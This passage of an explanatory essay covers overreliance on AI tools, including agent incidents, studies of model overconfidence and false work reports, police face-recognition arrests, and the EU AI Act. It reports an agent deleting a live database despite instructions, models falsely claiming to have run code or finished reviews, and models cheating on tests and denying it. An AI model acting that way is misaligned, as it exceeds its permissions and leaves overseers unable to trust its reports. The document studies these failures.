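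Delaying the deletion avoids this trade-off, because the script receives a response and continues while the data stays recoverable. People then only have to notice that the system is down, which is much easier than foreseeing the agent's mistake. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. That delay would not help with data that nobody looks at for a month.

Amazon's peer review relies instead on a second person, who could catch an excessive permission before an agent uses it. But in *Lifetime Well*, two lawyers signed the same motion and neither had read the cases. A reviewer needs time to look and some idea of what the agent might do with the access. Quinn notes that Amazon was asking for more human review while laying off thousands of employees.

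Railway now encourages customers to connect their agents through a dedicated server, which grants temporary access to chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. According to Abdelwahab, this means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is an overstatement, since an agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong moment, and one that finds an old token with full permissions on the computer can bypass the server. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups, which is a reason for customers to keep a copy somewhere else.

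## What AI models say about their own abilities and their own work

At Amazon and PocketOS, the people involved disagreed about what had gone wrong. One way to find out is to ask the agent. Operators also ask agents about their abilities before giving them a task. The answers are often wrong, so operators can form false beliefs by relying on them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. SFist (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to stop making changes. It then told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, couldn't restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work".

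Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback reverses database changes. The guide referred to the "development environment", however, which left some doubt about whether this applied to live data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

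The research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues reported that the model claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When questioned, it made up further details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

These models are now well out of date, but newer ones still make false statements about what they can do, what they have done and why they did it. People can use tests to check what a model can do and logs to check what it did, but they usually have no comparable record of why it did it.

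### Can a model predict its own success?

If a model could predict which tasks it would fail, an operator could check only those. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

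Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 software problems that needed changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that it would succeed. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
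|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the fix | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| How often a success got a higher estimate than a failure: | | | |
| – before any work | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| – after reading the fix | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| – after looking for bugs in the fix | 55% | 57% | 64% |

(Guessing would give 50% in the last three rows.)

A user who believed GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates would expect 27 failures in 100 tasks and get 65. If a careful review costs 40% as much as an undetected failure, this user would skip the review under the checking formula, even though the true failure rate justifies it.

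This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if someone has recorded how often the model was right. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical adjustment cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment doesn't change which fixes get the higher estimates, and the model was barely better than chance at giving higher estimates to the good ones. The user would know that about two-thirds of the fixes were bad, but not which ones.

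Reading the finished fix seems to have made the estimates less informative. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible-looking fix, an agent estimated 82%, but the fix failed. With only 100 tasks, the difference between the before and after estimates could be due to chance, although it was in the same direction for all three models.

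Telling the agent to look for bugs made its estimates more accurate but more than doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad fixes, which the statistical adjustment could have done without the extra cost. Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

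*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same overconfidence in later models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a type of task are a poor guide to their performance. Performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset, so an operator can't safely assume that a model that does well on one medical task will do well on another. Individual predictions were more informative than these self-ratings, since the models were more likely to be right when they predicted a very high or very low risk.

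Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched how the task turned out. The agent's early estimates became useful for identifying which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Its success rate didn't drop. The researchers used small models in text-based game worlds, and their results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive.

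### Asking a model how it would behave

An operator may also want to know whether an agent would, for example, delete a live database to fix a login error. The agent will probably answer that it wouldn't. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether you can learn anything about a particular model from such answers.

The researchers used nine existing tests of model behaviour, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each test had many conditions. In one test, a user pushed back against a model's correct answers to exam questions, and each exam subject was a condition. They measured how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict those rates. They tested nine models from six developers, and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

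They scored the predictions by correlation (r), which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also asked the same questions in other ways to see what asking a model about *itself* added.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the model's past behaviour | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
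| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The same model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | – | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | – | 0.35 |
| An outside model acting as analyst | – | 0.28 | – |

When the models had only a description to go on, their statements about themselves were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. More information helped, but an outside model made better use of a model's past behaviour than the model itself did. The average measured behaviour of the other models, obtained without asking any questions, predicted a model's behaviour better than any of these, at 0.53.

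The average of the other models predicted best where models resemble each other. It reached 0.83 on the test of ability, which measured how well models did in different subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model's own predictions reached 0.43 on that test, even when it could see the questions. Someone who wants to know where a new model is likely to fail would therefore do better to look up where similar models failed than to ask the model. But on one test of breaking rules while using tools, the average had no predictive value.

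Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering, and this was the only consistent effect. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them. Their evidence is good, since they fixed their main claims in advance and tested them on held-back data. But models may still have some self-knowledge, because when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions about itself added a little to what other models' behaviour already revealed. The largest models did no better than the small ones, though the uncertainty is large enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. The study measured tendencies, not simple facts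 such as whether a model has a web search tool, which the model's instructions often state.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about itself in narrow areas. The training also changed the behaviour, so those predictions partly described the model as it was before retraining.

### Reports of finished work

Agents often give false reports of which files they have read, even though they don't need to predict anything to report this correctly. Their commands and the results are in the text they work from.

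In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security holes. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model can handle at once. The researchers checked the log to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

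| What the agent did | Reviews | Share of all 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

In 988 of the reviews, the agent gave no warning of a gap, but it had covered every file in only 37% of them. A user who assumed that a review without a warning was complete would usually have been wrong.

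The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

Making agents delegate parts of the job to other agents led them to cover more files but didn't make the reports more honest. When a review was incomplete, the report hid the gap at least 83% of the time for each of the six models tested this way. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such helpers' claims without verifying them.

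The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of everyday use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

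The study also examined 339 claims that an agent withdrew after a user challenged it. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The same errors came back when the user restarted the server, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table. A user who checked only whether the code had changed would not have discovered that the claim was false. Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

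OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues doubt that such a narrow correction is enough, because three later OpenAI models in their test, all versions of GPT-5.6, hid that their file reviews were incomplete in 94% of such cases. But the reviews were possible, only tedious, so the training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to tedious ones.

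OpenAI reported a similar problem in November 2026 with its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company that builds its own agent on these models may have to write similar instructions itself.

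The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he points out that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time. If he is right, the omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

Asking the agent directly may not expose a false report. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a later report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. Cheating less often doesn't make a model's denials more reliable.

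Checking the report against the log is more promising. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to look up the evidence for each claim in a report. It scored 93% on a measure that weights recognising faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This suggests that a language model can check work reports well even if it writes them badly.

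### Why a confession is weak evidence

When the PocketOS agent wrote its "confession", the conversation already contained the deletion command, the project's rules and a question from Crane that implied something had gone badly wrong. A model can write a convincing explanation from these alone, even if it never worked on the task.

The confession cited the Git rule, so we know the rule was in the text the agent was working from, but not whether it played any part in the agent's decision to delete the disk. The rule may have had no effect, or the goal of fixing the login problem may have outweighed it, and the agent could have written the same confession in either case.

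Blandfort and Pawar's results are a further reason to doubt models' explanations of their own behaviour. A model with special access to the causes of its behaviour should have made better use of its own past record than an outsider could, but it did worse. Some explanations may still reflect the real cause, because Blandfort and Pawar also cite research by Anthropic that found that models have some ability to report on their internal states. But nobody can tell from the wording of a confession whether it is accurate.

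Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because the outcome can't have influenced it. But the reasoning can still be incomplete. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which models' written reasoning left out what had determined the answer.

Better still, an engineer could rebuild the situation with a harmless copy of the data and run the agent 100 times with the rule and 100 times without it. If it deleted the disk about equally often either way, the rule made little difference, regardless of the agent's confession. The engineer could test the effect of the misplaced password the same way.

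Confessions are still useful for finding out where to look. Yang and colleagues used agents' admissions to find claims that might be false, then checked each one against the record, which was inconclusive for 56 of the 395 claims. In the Replit case, the agent's statement that it had "panicked" gave engineers nothing to check or repair, but they could check and repair its access to a live database, which Replit changed.

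### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models' behavior that cover this problem. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also be honest about its mistakes and about what it did and didn't do. If it deliberately gives a user weaker work, it mustn't pretend otherwise.

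Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be open about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially when a reasonable user would want to know. Deliberately withholding important information counts as a kind of lying. A model that knowingly failed to mention a missing file would break this rule, but it is hard to show that an omission was deliberate. Smyth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the model's report with the log and ignoring intent. Their method also suits a user who only needs to know whether the work is finished.

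Both companies now test for such behaviour. Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The rules have not solved the problem. In the file reviews, Claude Opus 5 was the least misleading of the twelve models, but it still claimed a complete review in 59% of cases where it had missed files.

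A model can follow the rule about reporting its work because it has access to the log when it writes the report. Better training or an automatic check against the log could make reports follow the rule much more closely. The rule about confidence is harder to satisfy, because a model can state its confidence exactly as asked and still mislead the user if its estimates barely differ between tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail.

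## Written warnings and instructions: face recognition and the EU AI Act

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules that their models sometimes break. Police departments in the United States have a similar problem with face recognition. Many departments state in writing that a match is only a lead, not grounds for arrest, yet officers have arrested people on little or no other evidence.

A face recognition search begins with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of photos, such as mug shots, and returns the people who look most like the person in the probe. An examiner then picks one of these candidates as a lead or rejects them all. If the culprit has no photo in the database, every candidate is innocent but may still look a lot like the culprit.

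### Robert Williams and Detroit's rules

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of candidates and picked Robert Williams. She later testified that she had "loved" details such as the thickness of his cheeks, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Detroit police showed a Shinola employee six photos, including one of Williams, and the employee chose him. The police arrested Williams in January 2020.

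The local news site BridgeDetroit reported that the employee had not been there during the theft and was going by the surveillance video. The lineup added almost no new evidence, because Coulson and the employee had both compared Williams's face with the same footage.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on Williams's behalf. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* alleges that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no face recognition policy at the time of the search and no training on the technology's dangers. The city's police board did approve a policy in 2019, before the arrest, which stated that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

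That policy was well established by February 2023, but Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because of another false match. According to the trade site Biometric Update, police chief James White said the lineup in her case had broken department policy and compared it to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

In June 2024 the city settled with Williams without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024) and accepted detailed rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The rules are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Several correspond closely to what went wrong in his case.

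| Problem in the Williams case | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police relied on a match and a lineup | An arrest or warrant request needs other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data |
| The witness had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person can view a lineup |
| Police went straight from the match to the lineup | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect |
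| The magistrate allegedly lacked important facts | Police must attach the full lead report to the warrant request |
| Officers allegedly had no training | Detectives must learn how the searches work and when they fail |

Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead, and two senior officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows from it. An officer who breaks the policy can lose their job. The lead report carries a warning in capital letters that the result is not a positive identification. It must also list anything that makes the probe image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face, and how many other photos of the same person the database holds. If the database has five photos of a man and the software returned only one, the resemblance may be due to angle or lighting.

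The lineup rule may matter most. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to a lineup based on a match. As an invented example, suppose half of all leads are right and witnesses pick the real culprit from a lineup 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people in the lineup do, a witness will pick that suspect about one time in six. A pick then raises the chance that police have the right person from 50% to 83%. But the software selected this suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick raises the chance only to 57%.

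### How often officers ignored the warnings

The Washington Post found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence after a match. Officers in 15 of them, across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, usually against department policy. In one report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

The Post counted departments, not arrests, so its figures don't show how often this happens. An arrest without other evidence can also be right. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty. But the figures show that a written policy is not enough to make officers look for more evidence.

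Christopher Gatlin's case shows that a detective can disregard several warnings about face recognition. In August 2021, police in St. Louis arrested Gatlin on suspicion of beating a security guard on a train platform. The detective, Matthew Shute, had run a face recognition search on a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy described search results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from using them as the sole basis for any decision. The software's manual required a high-quality image. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first rejected Gatlin's photo and picked it only after another detective prompted him.

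Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute replied, "I do not." The policy and the manual were both correct, but nobody had required Shute to show that he had followed them.

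Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police. This is right in the case of Jason Vernau, whom Miami police arrested over a fraudulent cheque. The software had correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and officers never checked the time of his transaction. The argument is less convincing for Gatlin, because the software accepted an image of a half-hidden face and returned names.

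A warning can also fail to reach the person who needs it. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how Maryland police sought the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. She spent six months in jail. Detroit police attach the lead report to the warrant request, which at least ensures that the judge sees the caveats.

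New cases keep reaching the courts. Angela Lipps of Tennessee sued after spending six months in jail because of a false match by police in Fargo, North Dakota, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Burt explains in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) that the Reno, Nevada, police department's liability for a wrongful arrest may depend on how it trained its officers.

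In November 2026 a federal judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective in Florence, one of the departments the Post had examined. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Osorio's complaint cites the department's policy that a match is only a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. The department's written warning did not prevent Osorio's arrest, but it may help him win damages if the detective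 is found liable.

### Have Detroit's rules worked?

Detroit police now run far fewer face recognition searches. They ran 115 in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to its stricter policy. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that broke the policy that year. The latest Detroit case on the ACLU's 2026 national list of 14 wrongful arrests is Woodruff's.

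This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the rules make a wrongful arrest less likely once police have a match. If one search in 100 led to a known wrongful arrest before the settlement, and the rules only reduced the number of searches, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would still have had a 69% chance of producing none. Wrongful arrests can also take years to come to light. Maryland's mistake with Kimberlee Williams dates from 2021, but the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026.

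Better evidence may exist, because the settlement required the department to audit its earlier cases and establish which arrests had independent support. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit but could not immediately supply the findings. It also said it had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest or conviction. Without these findings and figures, nobody outside the department can tell how many guilty and how many innocent people have avoided arrest because of the stricter rules.

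### What a useful document contains

An operator deciding how much to rely on a tool needs to know what it is for, how accurate it is in the conditions at hand, how it fails, and who has to check what. An average accuracy figure can mislead. Face recognition is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but police often use dim security stills. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men.

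*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues, proposed one common format, the model card. This is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It covers intended uses, uses to avoid, how the developer tested the model, and how the results differ between groups and conditions. One example card in the paper, for a program that detects smiles, gives separate error rates by age and gender.

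The table compares a vague entry for a face recognition tool with a useful one. The figures are invented.

| | Vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Supports investigations" | "Suggests people in the county's mug shots who resemble a face in a still image. Does not establish identity." |
| Accuracy | "Industry-leading" | "When the person was in the database, the top candidate was right in 97 of 100 searches with clear photos, and 58 of 100 with dim stills." |
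| Known failures | "Results may vary" | "Returns candidates even if the person is not in the database or a mask covers half the face." |
| Checks | "Users should verify results" | "Before a lineup, the detective records evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face. A supervisor from outside the case signs the record." |

A detective with a dim still image would learn from the useful entry that the top candidate is wrong at least 42% of the time. The developer can supply the first three rows, but the police department has to write the last one, because only the department knows who is available to check.

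Detroit's lead report does well at setting out checks and who must sign for them, but its warnings about image quality include no error rates. The department may not have any. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody had independently tested the software's accuracy in the way police typically use it. A useful warning also has to reach the operator before the decision, unlike Railway's note about deleted backups, which Crane called "buried".

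### What the EU AI Act requires

In the United States, rules on face recognition vary by state and city. The EU AI Act sets common rules for AI across the European Union. The strictest apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in policing, hiring and medical devices. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and uses "operator" for the companies involved, not for the person using the tool.

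| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Yes |
| 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use that cover purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight | No |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | No |
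| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it | No |

Articles 13 and 26 together require much the same information as the useful entry above. The Act also makes it harder for a developer to promise one thing in an advertisement and another in the manual. A system's "intended purpose" includes what the developer claims in "promotional or sales materials", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

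The Act goes further for police face recognition. Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police. Article 26 prohibits police from making a decision that has harmful legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output. Both rules are weaker than Detroit's. Two people who compare the same two photos can make the same mistake, as Coulson and the Shinola employee did. And an officer with a match and a lineup could argue that the decision did not rest "solely" on the software, whereas Detroit's policy rules out that combination.

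The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before, the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as police face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they were supposed to follow. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

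The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Under the original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, developers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an employer no longer has to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A company must still do something about training, but it can comply even if its staff continue to misjudge the tool.

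Because of the delay, the Act won't oblige developers to tell deployers how accurate a high-risk system is until the end of 2027, though deployers already have to support their staff's understanding of it. Critics object to the Omnibus for different reasons. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), because the EU mostly gave itself more time.

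### Can the person in charge actually check?

The police officers in these cases usually had a way to check a match. They could have asked where the suspect had been, and in a New Jersey case they already had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. A rule that forces officers to use such evidence can therefore work. A similar rule would help less when someone supervises an AI agent, because they may have no practical way to check the agent's work.

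*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes current oversight because developers and lawmakers tell users to review outputs and prevent harm, even though an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users are also trying to get a job done while approving one step after another, and they soon approve without looking. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as a description of what it will do.

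Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to produce more output like this, which makes careful review even less likely.

Their claim that users lack the means to check is better supported than their claim about skills, which relies partly on users' own reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't establish that supervising an agent for a year makes a programmer worse at finding bugs. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but they don't show that it has happened.

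They propose remedies for both developers and deployers:

- **Before a decision:** users record their own view before they see the agent's, and the agent stops for explicit approval before a consequential step.
- **Less to review:** the agent works freely within set limits and presents related changes together, after software has checked whatever needs no human judgement.
- **Measuring the reviewer:** the employer plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the reviewer catches.
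- **Keeping skills:** people regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Incentives:** the reviewer does not benefit from approving the output, and no target rewards sheer volume.

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which employers rarely know. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, checking cost more than it saved if it caught fewer than a quarter of the errors. If a reviewer finds only four of 20 planted errors, the employer should change the job instead of asking for more care. But the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewer will look better than they are. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems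 that reduce overreliance. Some of their proposals are new, and they have not tested the full set together.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is plausible, though agents that improve quickly may also leave fewer errors to catch.

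Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, and several of their own remedies are tools of this kind. But a user who is too tired to read a short explanation will not read a longer one, and no interface can give a reviewer more time or the right expertise, which are up to the employer.

The last view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this yet, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' ratings will make oversight unnecessary, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. They would accept such ratings as part of an oversight system only if someone separately checks how well the raters reviewed the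 work.

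## Training users: trials with doctors and other operators

Employers in the EU must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, and RAND advises managers to teach people how a system fails, so that they develop "calibrated trust, not blind trust". If such training works, trained users should reject more of a tool's wrong answers than untrained users do, but no more of its right answers. Testing this requires a trained group, an untrained group, and a mix of right and wrong advice. Few trials have had all three, and the best-known trial with doctors had no untrained group.

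### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran that trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That is a lot of training by medical standards. In the cancer projects covered by *Implementation of AI in oncology*, most users got little or no formal training, and one group of trainee surgeons were shown a one-minute video.

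Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual references. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

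| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The score in the second row includes half marks for reasonable alternative diagnoses, according to the trial's entry on MedPath, so it isn't simply the share of correct diagnoses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that contained it.

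The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to bad advice. But everyone in it had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was automation bias. A physician who gets a wrong recommendation may be misled by it, but also loses the help of a correct one. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that the second loss could be large. It randomly gave some trained physicians access to a language model and left the others with conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that much help in three cases out of six would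 lower the average by about 14 points, the size of the drop in the trial with wrong advice.

So the wrong advice may have been little worse than no advice. The comparison is rough, since the physicians differed between the trials and scores were higher overall in the later one. But it matters for what a course should teach, because a physician who learns to doubt a wrong answer still needs to be able to find the right one.

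The companion trial also points to underreliance. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they must have passed up some good advice. Copying the model would have gained them about 39 points over conventional resources, and they achieved about 70% of that gain. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had run a similar trial with 50 physicians who were not required to take an AI course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians scored 76% with a model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. The physicians with the model therefore achieved about an eighth of the gain they could have had by copying it.

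This is only weak evidence that training helps people use good advice. The physicians in Pakistan started from much lower scores, the trials took place in different health systems, and people who complete a 20-hour AI course may be keener on AI to begin with.

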